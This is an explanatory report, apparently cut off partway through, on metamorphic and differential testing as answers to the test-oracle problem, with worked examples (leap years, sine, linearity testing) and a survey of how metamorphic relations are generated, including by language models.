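# Metamorphic and differential testing: checking software and AI models without known answers

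## What can a tester do when the right answer is unknown?

Metamorphic testing and differential testing are methods of finding faults in software when nobody knows the correct output in advance. In metamorphic testing, the tester runs one program on two or more related inputs and checks whether the outputs are related in the way correct outputs must be. In differential testing, the tester gives the same input to several programs that should agree and investigates any disagreement. Both methods come from conventional software engineering, and researchers have since applied them to neural networks and language models, for which known answers are often even scarcer.

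In an ordinary test, the tester picks an input, runs the program on it and compares the output with an answer already known to be right. The program or trained model is the *system under test*. A *test case* is the input plus whatever the tester needs to judge the output. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) illustrates ordinary testing with a small function, isLeapYear. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a century year must also be divisible by 400, so 2024 and 2000 are leap years and 1900 is not. If the function returns "false" for 1900, the tester can accept that output only if someone or something already knows that 1900 was not a leap year.

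A *test oracle* is any procedure that distinguishes acceptable from unacceptable behaviour in the system under test. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to Howden's *Theoretical and Empirical Studies of Program Testing* (1978). Howden later described the oracle as an external mechanism for checking output, in a passage that the software tester Michael Bolton reproduces on DevelopSense. Howden's examples were tables, hand-calculated values, simulated results and informal descriptions of the requirements.

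Authors define "oracle" differently. Patel and Hierons (2018), in *A mapping study on testing non-testable systems*, use the word only for a mechanism that predicts the expected output and compares the actual output with it. By that definition, metamorphic testing is what testers do when they have no oracle. Barr and colleagues define an oracle more broadly, as something that accepts or rejects records of a system's inputs and outputs but may leave some records undecided. A metamorphic check then counts as an oracle, though a limited one. The broader definition is more useful here because it lets us ask which wrong outputs each method would reject.

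The difficulty of getting a reliable oracle is called the *oracle problem*, and it holds back the automation of testing more than the choice of inputs does. Barr and colleagues observe that researchers had spent nearly four decades on generating test inputs automatically, but none of the advances helped anyone tell whether the resulting outputs were right. *Nexus* (2025), a paper on writing tests with language models, reports a small experiment that shows the same imbalance. The researchers asked GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, to write complete tests from the plain-language problem descriptions in seven benchmarks, then checked every wrong test by hand. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, 89% of the wrong tests had a wrong expected output and 11% had a bad input. On the other benchmarks, the expected output was the fault in roughly 80% or more of the wrong tests. These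 percentages don't show how often the model wrote wrong tests, and a stronger model would presumably write fewer of them. Still, the split makes sense, because writing the expected output requires solving the problem, while inventing an input only requires knowing what inputs look like.

### Programs that nobody can check

For some programs, a tester cannot work out the expected output with reasonable effort. In *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*, Weyuker (1982) called a program non-testable if no oracle for it exists, or if determining the correct output is possible in theory but takes impractical effort. She distinguished three kinds of case.

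The first consists of programs that people write to find out the answer. An astronomer who already knew the path of a newly discovered comet would have no reason to write a program to compute it. Many machine-learning programs belong here. Patel and Hierons give them as an example of software designed to discover new knowledge, and *Identifying Implementation Bugs in Machine Learning based Image Classifiers using Metamorphic Testing* (2018) likewise classifies machine-learning algorithms as non-testable.

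Other programs produce too much output to check in full. A clerk can recompute any one payslip from a payroll run of a hundred thousand, but will not recompute them all.

In the last kind, the tester does have an oracle, but for a different program. Someone who believes that every fourth year is a leap year will see a leap-year function return "false" for 1900 and report a fault, even though the function is correct. Nothing in the test itself reveals the tester's mistake.

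Weyuker called such programs "non-testable", but she pointed out that a tester can often be certain that a result is wrong without knowing the right one. Bolton's example on DevelopSense is the cosine function, whose values all lie between −1 and 1, so an output of 4.2 must be wrong. This kind of check is a *partial oracle*. It can reject some wrong behaviour but cannot confirm that an output is right, since an output of 0.3 lies within the range and may still be wrong.

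A partial oracle can be enough to find errors. One of Bolton's readers described testing a tool that made complicated rule-based calculations while an expert slowly worked out the expected results. Before the expert's figures arrived, the reader had found two definite errors, one of them a value that went up when it should have gone down, and the programmers had corrected both. This is only an anecdote in a comment thread, but the reader was using the reasoning of metamorphic testing, without the name, by changing the input and checking whether the output moved in the right direction.

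Davis and Weyuker had proposed a different remedy in 1981. A second team would independently write a program from the same specification, perhaps in a different programming language, and testers would run both programs on the same inputs. Davis and Weyuker called the second program a *pseudo-oracle* because it has no special authority and may well be the faulty one. If the outputs differ, at least one program is wrong or the specification allows two readings, so the programmers have a definite problem to investigate. Agreement is harder to interpret, as both programs could be right or both teams could have made the same mistake. Engineers of fault-tolerant systems had a similar idea, called N-version programming, in which several versions run side by side and the system uses the majority output.

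A pseudo-oracle also requires a second development project, which few organisations will pay for. That may be why testers have developed so many cheaper alternatives. The 2018 paper on image classifiers lists several: checks against benchmark data, assertions inside the code, comparisons with earlier versions of the program, and inputs so simple that the right answer is obvious.

### Where a verdict can come from

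Barr and colleagues searched Google Scholar and Microsoft Academic Search for work on test oracles and collected 694 publications from 1978 to 2012. They sorted them into four classes by the information the oracle relies on.

*Specified* oracles are the largest class, with 317 publications. They rely on a written description, usually in a formal notation, of what the program must do. DAISTS, an early system of this kind, used equations about data structures. One equation concerns a stack, which is a pile of items where a program can add or remove items only at the top. If the program pushes an item onto a stack that isn't full and then pops it off, the result must be the original stack. DAISTS evaluated the equation, ran the corresponding operations of the real program and compared the results. A mismatch meant a fault in the program or in the equation.

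*Derived* oracles (245 publications) are based on information other than a formal statement of the requirements, such as documentation, records of earlier runs or another version of the program. Regression testing is a common example. After changing a program, developers rerun the old tests and treat the previous version's outputs as the expected results. This works only to the extent that the previous version was correct.

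*Implicit* oracles (76) require no knowledge of the particular program, because a crash or a buffer overflow is almost always a fault. Fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program random inputs until something breaks, depends on them. Barr and colleagues mention exceptions such as systems designed to find crashes, for which crashing may be the desired behaviour.

The remaining 56 publications cover cases where there is *no automated oracle* and a person has to judge the output. Research can then reduce the effort this takes. Afshan and colleagues, for example, used a statistical model of language to steer a test generator towards readable strings, and found that people evaluated the resulting tests faster and more accurately.

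These counts come from keyword searches of the research literature, nearly half of which presupposes some kind of specification, so they do not show what testers do in practice. According to Barr and colleagues, most testers in industry have no formal specifications, assertions or automated partial oracles, and check the outputs by hand.

Differential testing belongs in the derived class because it uses a pseudo-oracle. Mughal and Bilal, who reviewed 83 studies of oracles that language models write or act as, put comparison with a reference implementation in that class. They rank such comparisons by independence. An independently developed reference gives the strongest grounds for a verdict, comparison among existing implementations gives weaker grounds, and agreement among several programs written by the same language model gives the weakest. They base this ranking on argument, not measured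 error rates. They also had to add a class that the older taxonomy lacks, for verdicts based only on what a language model learned in training.

Metamorphic testing is harder to classify. A metamorphic relation is a property of the *correct* function, so it could be called a small piece of specification, as Barr and colleagues concede. They still classed it under derived oracles because testers usually infer relations by inspecting the program. That seems to me a matter of habit more than principle. Adding 400 to a year never changes whether it is a leap year, and anyone can work this out from the calendar rules without reading the code.

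### The two methods

A metamorphic test starts from an ordinary *source input* and applies a fixed transformation to produce a *follow-up input*. The *metamorphic relation* is the condition that the correct outputs for the two inputs must satisfy. *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the idea with a database. Suppose a tester searches for customers over forty, then loosens the query to customers over thirty. The tester may not know how many customers either query should find, but if the second finds fewer than the first, there is a fault. The same pattern suits a model that screens loan applications. If the model refuses an applicant, it should still refuse when the applicant's income falls and everything else stays the same. A tester can check this without judging whether the applicant deserved the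 loan. Patel and Hierons' review of testing without an oracle covers 137 studies across five families of technique, of which metamorphic testing received the most attention.

*Differential testing* runs the same input through implementations that should agree and reports any difference. Davis and Weyuker would have had the second program written specially, but testers now often use existing programs, such as rival compilers for one programming language. Patel and Hierons require only that a reference implementation provide some of the same functions as the system under test, and the tester then keeps to inputs that exercise those shared functions. In the notation of Barr and colleagues, slightly simplified, a differential check takes two programs f₁ and f₂ and one input x, and accepts if f₁(x) = f₂(x). A metamorphic check takes a single program f and at least two inputs, and accepts if f(x₁),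 f(x₂) and so on satisfy the metamorphic relation. Metamorphic testing therefore needs no second program, but somebody has to think of the relation.

### False alarms and missed faults

Either method can produce a *false alarm*, where it reports a violation although no output is wrong, or a *missed fault*, where a fault's wrong outputs pass the check.

The leap-year function can illustrate both a missed fault and a false alarm. Suppose the function checks only whether the year is divisible by 4. It then wrongly returns "true" for both 1900 and 2300. Because the two outputs agree, the relation "adding 400 years changes nothing" holds and the check misses the fault. Now suppose the function is correct but the tester writes down a wrong relation, "adding 4 years changes nothing". The function correctly returns "true" for 1896 and "false" for 1900, so the check raises a false alarm. Differential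 testing can fail in the same two ways. If two programmers both forget the rule about centuries, their programs will agree on 1900 and both be wrong. A program for the older Julian calendar, in which every fourth year is a leap year, will disagree with isLeapYear about 1900 even though each is correct for its own calendar.

Having people vet the rules before anyone relies on them could prevent false alarms, but some evidence suggests that vetting is harder than it sounds. Daikon is a tool that infers rules a program seems to follow when it runs. Some of these rules are wrong, and a person is supposed to remove them. Barr and colleagues report a study by Staats and colleagues in which people misclassified half of the incorrect rules that Daikon had inferred from a set of Java programs.

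The literature has technical words for an oracle that avoids one error or the other, "sound" and "complete", but authors use them in opposite senses. Write D(a) for "the oracle accepts the test record a", and G(a) for "the behaviour in a really is correct". G is an ideal judge, which Barr and colleagues call the ground truth and which nobody possesses outside trivial cases. They define an oracle as

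- sound if D(a) ⇒ G(a), so that everything it accepts is right and it misses no faults;
- complete if G(a) ⇒ D(a), so that it accepts everything that is right and raises no false alarms.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, describe their approach to testing AI models as an instance of metamorphic testing and say that they favour soundness over completeness. By soundness they mean that every violation they find is a real bug. In symbols, this is ¬D(a) ⇒ ¬G(a), meaning that whatever the check rejects is wrong. This is logically equivalent to G(a) ⇒ D(a), which is how Barr and colleagues define *completeness*. Fluri and colleagues also accept that their checks may miss some bugs, which they call incompleteness but Barr and colleagues would call unsoundness.

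Both usages are valid, but they apply soundness to different claims. Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if the outputs it accepts are correct, whereas Fluri and colleagues call it sound if the bugs it reports are real. An oracle that accepts every output never raises a false alarm, so it is perfectly sound in Fluri and colleagues' sense but about as unsound as an oracle can be in the other.

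Barr and colleagues note that an oracle cannot in general avoid both false alarms and missed faults, so a tester has to choose which to risk more. Fluri and colleagues mostly use relations that must hold without exception, and accept that they will find fewer bugs. They add that a tester could relax this requirement, collect more suspicious cases and have a person review them. Since "sound" could describe either policy, this report uses "false alarm" and "missed fault" from here on.

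## How does a metamorphic check work, and what does it prove?

Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) introduced the method in a technical report, *Metamorphic Testing*. They argued that tests a program has passed, which testers usually set aside, can still help find faults. Starting with an input the program had apparently handled correctly, they assumed the program was faulty anyway and asked which mistakes programmers commonly make in that kind of software. They then used the input and its output to build new inputs to expose those mistakes.

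One of their faulty programs performs a binary search, which finds a number in a sorted list by comparing it with the middle entry and then searching only the half where the number could be. When this version moves to the upper half, it skips one entry too many. In the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, it correctly finds 25 in position 6. If that answer is right, the neighbours 18 and 40 must be in positions 5 and 7, but the program finds neither.

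Another program solves simultaneous equations by Gaussian elimination, which combines the equations step by step until each contains a single unknown. At every step the program must choose which equation to work with, and a variable that it uses for the choice starts with the wrong value. Chen and colleagues gave it these equations:

- x + 2y + 3z = 1
- 2x + 2y + 3z = 1
- 3x + 3y + 3z = 1

The program returns x = 0, y = 0, z = 1/3, and substituting these values into the equations confirms that they are correct. Changing the order of the equations does not change their solution. But when the tester swaps the second and third equations, according to Chen and colleagues, the program reports that no solution exists. Checking the first answer more carefully would not have exposed this fault, because that answer was correct.

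In both examples, the tester could have checked the outputs another way, but that is rarely practical for a program that finds the shortest route through a large network. In a small example, such a program returned a route of length 34 from point c to point a, passing through b. If the links run both ways, the program must also return 34 for the shortest distance from a to c. The shortest distances it returns from c to b and from b to a must add up to 34 as well. These extra runs expose the fault, even though the tester has no independent source for the true shortest distance.

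Chen and colleagues required that building a new test and checking its result take less time than running the program. They also wanted the tests to work in live systems, where nobody normally verifies the outputs and the tests must not alter stored data.

*A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) reports that Blum and others had already checked numerical programs against identities, which require two expressions to be equal. Chen and colleagues allowed any relation between outputs, including inequalities such as the one between the two customer searches. Segura and colleagues tried a similar check on Google. Searching for "metamorphic" gave about 4.2 million results and the narrower "metamorphic testing" gave 8,380, so the relation held.

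### The procedure and the formal statement

Segura and colleagues divide the method into three steps:

1. Find a metamorphic relation, with a rule for producing the follow-up inputs.
2. Choose source inputs by any ordinary method, such as picking them at random.
3. Produce the follow-up inputs, run the program on the source and follow-up inputs, and check the relation.

A tool can repeat the last two steps on its own until it finds a violation or runs out of time. The first step usually requires someone who knows the subject.

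To state the relation formally, write f for the correct function and p for the program that is supposed to compute it. A metamorphic relation for f involves at least two inputs x₁, …, xₙ and has the form

if P(x₁, …, xₙ), then Q(x₁, …, xₙ, f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)).

P is a condition on the inputs, and Q is a condition that the correct outputs must satisfy whenever P holds. In the route example, P requires that the links run both ways and that the second input swaps the start and the destination. Q requires the two distances to be equal. Fluri and colleagues later used the same form for their checks on chess engines.

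The relation is a fact about f. To run the test, the tester replaces f with p in the relation and checks whether Q still holds for the chosen inputs. If all of p's outputs on those inputs are correct, they equal f's outputs, so Q must hold. If Q fails, at least one output is therefore wrong, but the test doesn't show which. This argument requires the relation to be true of f, but the tester doesn't need to know any of f's values.

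### How much a passed check leaves open

The sine function is a convenient example because we can work out exactly which wrong programs would pass. For any angle x in radians (π radians is 180 degrees), sin(π − x) = sin x. If the source input is x = 1.234, the follow-up input is π − 1.234, or about 1.9076. A correct program returns about 0.9438 for both, but the tester only has to compare the two outputs. Because a computer cannot store π exactly, the comparison must allow enough rounding error to avoid false alarms, but not so much that it hides small faults.

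Suppose the programmer has mistakenly treated the inputs as degrees. The program then returns about 0.0215 for the source input and 0.0333 for the follow-up. Both outputs are wrong, and the check fails. A program that went wrong only for inputs above π/2 would also fail, but only its follow-up output would be wrong. The tester could not determine from the violation alone which of these had happened.

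Passing the check doesn't prove that the program computes sine correctly. A program that returns 0 for every input would also pass, as would one that computes 2 sin x, which returns about 1.8876 both times. Adding a second relation, sin(−x) = −sin x, wouldn't rule out either program, because 0 = −0 and 2 sin(−x) = −2 sin x.

A third relation, sin²x + sin²(π/2 − x) = 1, rules out both wrong programs. For x = 1.234, the correct sines are about 0.9438 and 0.3305, and their squares add up to 1. The squares add up to 0 for the first program and to 4 for the second.

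But −sin x and sin 3x also pass all three checks, although sin 3x gives about −0.5315 at 1.234, where the correct value is 0.9438. The tester can rule out both with an ordinary test against a known answer, sin(π/2) = 1, since both functions equal −1 there. Even then, passing doesn't establish that a program computes the sine, because the function sin 5x passes the three checks and this test but returns −0.1129 at 1.234.

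| What the program computes | Output at 1.234 | sin(π − x) = sin x | sin(−x) = −sin x | sin²x + sin²(π/2 − x) = 1 | sin(π/2) = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sin x (correct) | 0.9438 | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| 0 | 0 | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| 2 sin x | 1.8876 | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| −sin x | −0.9438 | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| sin 3x | −0.5315 | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| sin 5x | −0.1129 | pass | pass | pass | pass |

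A more elaborate identity does not solve the problem. Segura and colleagues mention one from work on fault tolerance, which splits x into a + b:

sin x = sin a · sin(π/2 − b) + sin(π/2 − a) · sin b.

A program that computes sin 5x instead of sin x satisfies this relation for every a and b. Checking a second known value, at π/4, would expose that error, but it would miss a program that computes sin 9x, because sin 9x equals sin x at that point.

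A programmer is unlikely to write sin 9x by accident, and the relations rule out more likely mistakes, such as confusing degrees with radians. But a pass only narrows the set of functions that the program could be computing, and even that assumes the relation holds for every input, when the tester has checked only some.

### Program checkers

For certain problems, a passed check justifies confidence in an output. Mori and Itoh, in *On Checkers, Self-Testers, and Self-Debuggers*, credit Blum and Kannan with *program checking*. A program checker is a program that tests whether a single output of another program is correct, and it may run that other program on more inputs to do so.

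Kompella and Adleman (1991), in *Fast Checkers for Cryptography*, restate Blum's definition. The checker receives an input I and a number k that sets how reliable the verdict must be. It has to meet two conditions:

- If the program is correct on every input, the checker outputs CORRECT with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ.
- If the program's output for I is wrong, the checker outputs BUGGY with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ.

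With k = 20, a wrong output has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of passing the checker. If the output for I is right but the program is faulty elsewhere, the checker may give either verdict. The checker must also run much faster than any program that solves the problem, not counting the time spent on its calls to the program being checked. Without this rule, anyone could "check" a program by writing another one and comparing the answers.

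A good example is a program that decides whether two networks are *isomorphic*, meaning that relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. A research grant abstract on Grantome explains that a "yes" is easy to check if the program supplies the relabelling, but a "no" comes with no such evidence, so the checker has to run more tests on the program. It picks one of the two networks by coin toss, shuffles its labels at random, and runs the program to see whether the result is isomorphic to the first network.

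If the networks are different, a correct program will answer "yes" whenever the coin chose the first network and "no" whenever it chose the second. If the original "no" was wrong, the two networks are isomorphic, and a shuffled copy of one is indistinguishable from a shuffled copy of the other. The program's answer then matches the coin only by chance, half of the time, so a wrong "no" passes k rounds with probability 1/2ᵏ.

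Kompella and Adleman built a checker for programs that compute modular exponentiation, the remainder after dividing aᵇ by m. RSA encryption depends on this calculation. Their checker uses the identity aᵇ · aᶠ = aᵇ⁺ᶠ, where all results are remainders after division by m. It picks f at random, runs the program for the exponents b, f and b + f, and checks whether the first two outputs multiply to give the third. In the simple case where m is prime, a wrong output for b must violate the identity if the outputs for f and b + f are right.

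This is a metamorphic relation, but the checker also gathers some evidence on whether the other outputs are correct. Before using the identity on b, it tests whether the program is right for at least 5/6 of the exponents in a suitable range. If it is, a random f is reasonably likely to give two correct outputs for comparison. The checker computes the smallest cases directly, then uses the program itself to extend the test to longer exponents.

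Chen and colleagues pointed out that a checker stops after judging the output, whereas metamorphic testing goes on to look for faults that the output did not reveal. A checker that substituted the solution into the three equations above would correctly accept it but miss the fault in the program.

### The linearity test

Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld found a way to show that a program that computes a *linear* function is right on most inputs. A function f is linear if f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for all x and y. The inputs and outputs belong to finite groups, such as the whole numbers from 0 to 100 with addition that wraps round to 0 after 100. In that group, multiplying by 3 is a linear function.

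The test picks x and y independently and uniformly at random, runs the program on x, y and x + y, and checks whether f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). This is a metamorphic relation with three inputs, where the input relation P is x₃ = x₁ + x₂ and the output relation Q is f(x₃) = f(x₁) + f(x₂).

A small number of runs cannot show that the program is exactly linear, since it may be wrong on a single input that the test never uses. The runs can show that it is *close* to linear. Let δ be the smallest fraction of inputs on which the program differs from any linear function. Bellare, Coppersmith and colleagues, in *Linearity Testing in Characteristic Two*, report the result that Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld proved:

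Pr[one random trial fails] ≥ 2δ/9.

Moshkovitz and Minton (2010), in *Linearity Testing*, prove a slightly stronger version for functions that turn a string of bits into a single bit. If the failure rate is below 2/9, the program differs from some linear function on a fraction of inputs that is at most twice the failure rate. For example, a program with a failure rate of 1% differs from a linear function on at most 2% of inputs. Rubinfeld and Chronis (2006) state a sharper bound, which would lower that 2% to 0.5%.

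A tester can only estimate the failure rate, but a few hundred runs can be enough. If the rate were 1% or more, the program would have less than a 1% chance of passing 460 independent trials in a row, however many possible inputs there are.

To show that a function f that usually satisfies the equation must be close to one that always does, the proof constructs the second function, g, by majority vote. If f were linear, f(x) would equal f(x + y) − f(y) for every y, so each y gives an estimate of f(x) from two other outputs. The value g(x) is the most common estimate. For bits, subtraction is the same as addition because 1 + 1 = 0, so the estimate is f(x + y) + f(y). The proof assumes that the failure rate is below 2/9.

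**The estimates mostly agree.** Fix x and choose y and z at random. Their two estimates of f(x) are equal exactly when

f(y) + f(z) = f(x + y) + f(x + z).

The left side equals f(y + z) if the linearity equation holds for its pair. The right side also equals f(y + z) if the equation holds for its pair, because the two x's cancel. The equation fails for each pair with probability below 2/9, so it holds for both, and the estimates agree, with probability above 5/9. Let q be the fraction of y's that give the most common estimate. Two random estimates agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Since q is at least 1/2, this can exceed 5/9 only if q is greater than 2/3.

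**The function g is exactly linear.** Take any x and y, and choose z at random. Each of these equations fails for less than a third of the possible z's:

- g(x) = f(z) + f(x + z)
- g(y) = f(z) + f(y + z)
- g(x + y) = f(x + z) + f(y + z)

At least one z must therefore satisfy all three. Adding the first two cancels f(z) and leaves g(x) + g(y) = g(x + y). This equation does not contain z, and x and y were arbitrary, so it holds for every x and y.

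**The function f is close to g.** Wherever f(x) differs from g(x), at least half of the y's give an estimate that disagrees with f(x), so the linearity equation fails for those y's. The overall failure rate is therefore at least half the fraction of inputs on which f and g differ, which gives the bound of δ/2.

The threshold of 2/9 matters in other groups. Moshkovitz and Minton give the example of rounding a number from 0 to 8 to the nearest multiple of 3, in arithmetic where 9 counts as 0. This function passes 7/9 of all trials, yet it agrees with no linear function on more than a third of inputs. A tester who did not know the theorem would find a 78% pass rate encouraging. Such a function cannot exist with bits, because Bellare and colleagues proved that the failure probability there is at least δ.

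### Correcting the program's answers

A program that is right on most inputs may still be wrong on the one a user needs. But if the program is meant to compute a linear function, the user can get the right answer from its outputs on other inputs. Rubinfeld and Chronis give the example of a program that should return its input unchanged but returns 2 when the input is 3. Adding its outputs for 1 and 2 gives the correct answer, 3.

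Suppose a program p agrees with a linear function g on at least 7/8 of inputs, and the user wants g(x). Running p on x again would repeat any mistake, so the user picks a random y and computes p(y) + p(x − y). The inputs y and x − y are each uniformly random on their own, so p is wrong on each with probability at most 1/8. Both outputs are therefore right with probability at least 3/4, and in that case they add up to g(x).

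The user repeats this with new random values of y and takes the most common result. According to *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003), 12 ln(1/β) repetitions bring the chance of a wrong answer below β. For a one-in-a-million chance, that means 166 repetitions, or 332 runs of the program. The method works for every x, including those where p is wrong.

All this concerns the linear function that p is close to, which may not be the one the programmer intended. Suppose a program should compute the remainder of x after division by R, but instead computes the remainder of 2x. The program passes every linearity trial, and self-correction reliably returns the wrong answer. A program that always returns 0 passes too. The test accepts all 2ⁿ linear functions on strings of n bits.

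Warmbrand adds a *neighbour test*, from the work of Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld, to identify the right linear function. For the remainder program, it checks whether p(z + 1) = p(z) + 1 for random z. If p is close to a linear function g, the difference g(z + 1) − g(z) is always g(1), so the check passes for most z if g(1) = 1 and fails for most z otherwise. If g(1) = 1, linearity determines the rest of the function: g(2) = 2, g(3) = 3 and so on, with each result reduced to its remainder after division by R. Running the program only on 1 would be less reliable, because the program could be wrong on that input.

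With 5,177 linearity trials and 192 neighbour trials, the complete test of the remainder program has at least a 99% chance of passing a program that is wrong on at most 1/432 of inputs, and at least a 99% chance of rejecting one that is wrong on at least 1/8. Programs between those limits may pass or fail. Self-correction works for error rates up to 1/8, so a program that passes is very likely one whose answers the user can correct.

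Similar methods work for multiplying integers, matrices and polynomials, and for modular exponentiation. In each case, the user can replace a difficult input with random ones and combine their outputs into the desired answer. The identity sin(π − x) = sin x doesn't allow this, because it connects x with only one other input. If the program gives the same wrong output for both, the check will pass no matter how often the tester repeats it.

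## Where do metamorphic relations come from, and how many are needed?

Finding the relation is the hardest step of a metamorphic test to automate, and for years testers did it case by case, using their knowledge of the subject. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Metamorphic Relation Generation*, date the first paper on a systematic method to 2008, ten years after metamorphic testing was introduced. They counted 75 such papers by the end of 2023, 57 of them from 2019 or later.

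### Relations that people work out

People can find relations by hand without much training, at least for programs they understand. For *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?* (2014), Liu, Kuo and colleagues recruited computing students from four universities who had no practical testing experience. After three hours of training, each student worked alone on one or two programs, with 90 minutes per program to list as many relations as possible. For five programs, the students proposed 99 distinct valid relations and 11 invalid ones. The trainers checked every relation against the specification and could usually spot an invalid one in less than a minute by reading it. Any invalid relation they missed would have raised false alarms.

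The valid relations immediately exposed three real faults in two of the programs, both from published code. One program multiplies sparse matrices, which consist mostly of zeros. A line in it set the wrong array element, and 17 of the 22 relations for that program detected the mistake.

Testers can save some of this work by starting from a general pattern. Li and colleagues describe one for search engines: if every page that matches query B must also match query A, then B cannot return more pages than A. The earlier Google example, which added a word to a search, follows this pattern. So does the rule that adding an alternative with OR should never reduce the number of results.

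A tester can also chain two relations if the follow-up input of the first can serve as the source input of the second. For the sine function, sin(π − x) = sin x followed by sin(−x) = −sin x gives sin(x − π) = −sin x. In experiments that Li and colleagues review, chained relations were normally more effective for the effort required than their components used separately. But the chained check skips the intermediate input, π − x, so it cannot detect a fault that affects only that input.

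METRIC is a more methodical procedure. In the paper *METRIC*, Chen, Poon and Xie built it into a tool and found it effective in an experiment. The tester lists the properties of the input that matter and divides each into a few choices. For a program that prices museum tickets, the properties might be the visitor's age (child or adult) and the day (weekday or weekend). Each valid combination of choices describes a kind of input, such as "child, weekday". The tool presents two combinations at a time, and the tester decides whether their outputs must be related in a definite way. If children always pay half the adult price, the output for "child, weekday" must be half the output for "adult, weekday", which is a metamorphic relation. If no rule connects the two prices, the tester moves on to another pair.

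METRIC makes testers less likely to overlook a relation, but the tester's own judgement is the only check on whether each relation is valid. Accepting an invalid relation leads to false alarms. The tester may also reject a valid relation that might have found a fault.

### Relations from code and language models

In 2013, Kanewala and Bieman tried to predict relations from a program's code, as Li and colleagues describe. They drew a graph of the order in which each program's steps could run. A machine-learning classifier then used features of the graph to predict which relations from a fixed list the program should satisfy. They tested this on 48 numerical functions, such as averages, using *mutants*, which are copies of a program that each contain a small deliberate fault. The predicted relations detected most of the mutants. But the classifier works from code that may be faulty, so someone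 still has to compare its predictions with what the program is meant to do.

A language model can suggest relations without a fixed list. In another study that Li and colleagues review, researchers asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) for relations to test the parking module of a self-driving system. The quality of the relations varied with how complex the system was, how precise the scenario was and how many relations they requested. People had to check the relations or question the model further before relying on them. Li and colleagues expect this approach to suit people who write software for their own field, because they may know little about testing but can recognise a false claim about their subject.

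*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews 93 studies and reports that research combining the two has grown quickly since 2024. Researchers now use language models to propose relations from requirements, documentation and source code, and to write the code that produces follow-up inputs. In some systems, the model also runs the tests, checks the results and revises the tests in a loop.

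Generating relations this way takes little effort, but checking them may take a lot. About one in ten of the students' relations was invalid, and a trainer could read all 110 in an afternoon. If a model produced thousands at the same error rate, checking them would be a substantial job. The trainers also knew the programs well, and vetting can go badly wrong, as it did with the rules Daikon inferred.

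### Round-trip checks

Some programs have an inverse that recovers the input from the output, which provides a ready-made relation. *Can Metamorphic Relations be Automatically Discovered?* (2023) gives the example decode(encode(x)) = x. Yu and Guo (2023), in *Retromorphic Testing*, treat such round trips as a method of their own, with three modes:

- In *forward* mode, the system under test runs first and a second program reverses its output. To test a sine program, the tester checks that arcsin(sin x) = x.
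- In *backward* mode, the second program runs first, so the check is sin(arcsin x) = x.
- In *integrated* mode, the system under test does both jobs. A program that computes 1/x should return the original number if the tester runs it twice.

Yu and Guo illustrate the benefit with the discrete Fourier transform, which converts a series of N measurements, numbered from 0 to N − 1, into the frequencies it contains. Each output is a weighted sum of the measurements. In output k, measurement m has the weight e^(−2πjkm/N), where j is the square root of −1. Their faulty program has 1 instead of 2 in the exponent.

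They first tried the metamorphic relation that adding a constant to the first measurement should add the same constant to every output. The faulty program passes this test because the first measurement is number 0, so its exponent is 0 and its weight is 1 whether the programmer typed 1 or 2. The round trip exposes the fault, because the series 1, 0, 1, 0 comes back as 0.75, 0.68, 0.5, 0.32. A metamorphic relation that changed the later measurements could have exposed it too, so this example doesn't show that round trips are stronger in general.

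Round trips also miss faults when the two programs have matching errors. If the sine and arcsine programs both wrongly work in degrees, every angle between −π/2 and π/2 comes back unchanged. In integrated mode, a program that returns its input would pass the test for 1/x.

### Relations that hold only for some inputs

The check arcsin(sin x) = x is valid only between −π/2 and π/2. For x = 2, correct sin and arcsin programs together return about 1.14, and a tester who forgot the restriction would report a fault. Segura and colleagues therefore allow a relation to have a precondition that limits its source inputs, but the tester may not know what the precondition should be.

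In *Bug or not Bug?* (2023), Duque-Torres, Pfahl and colleagues tried to find preconditions from test data. They tested a toy calculator, which adds, subtracts and multiplies, on 100 random pairs of digits. One of their relations was that multiplying both inputs by a constant greater than 1 increases the result. The calculator's answers were all correct, but this relation was too broad to hold for every input. For addition, it failed only when both inputs were 0, which happened in 1% of cases. For multiplication, it failed in the 11% of cases where at least one input was 0. It also fails for subtraction when the first number is smaller. For example, 3 − 5 = −2, but doubling both inputs gives −4.

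To find the pattern, Duque-Torres and colleagues recorded each pair of inputs and whether it violated the relation. An algorithm then searched these records for conditions that always accompanied a violation, such as "the first input is smaller than the second". The tester can add such conditions to the relation, but should check them first. For example, the published rules for subtraction list equal inputs as both violating and satisfying the relation. Arithmetic resolves this contradiction, since a difference of 0 stays 0 and does not increase.

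A more serious problem is that the records show what the program does, which may not be what it should do. Suppose the calculator's addition function subtracts by mistake. Swapping the inputs then changes the result unless they are equal. The algorithm would suggest that swapping leaves the result unchanged only for equal inputs, and with that restriction the faulty function would pass. Duque-Torres and colleagues have a tester look for obvious faults before the algorithm runs. But they also assume that a relation doesn't apply to a function if every run violates it, and a bad enough fault could make every run violate a relation that should apply.

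The trainers in the student experiment avoided this mistake by judging the relations against the specifications. If they had discarded every relation that the sparse-matrix program violated, they would have lost all 17 that exposed its fault. A language model that revises relations whenever a test fails could make the same mistake.

### How close a few relations come to a full oracle

Liu and colleagues also measured how many faults the students' relations could detect. After correcting the three real faults, they generated 4,733 mutants of the five programs and compared metamorphic testing with two benchmarks. The weaker benchmark ran 1,000 random inputs and counted a mutant as detected only if it crashed. The stronger one used the same inputs but also compared each output with the corrected program's output, which served as a full oracle. Metamorphic testing also used at most 1,000 inputs,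 including follow-up inputs.

They scored a set of relations by

(m − c) / (o − c),

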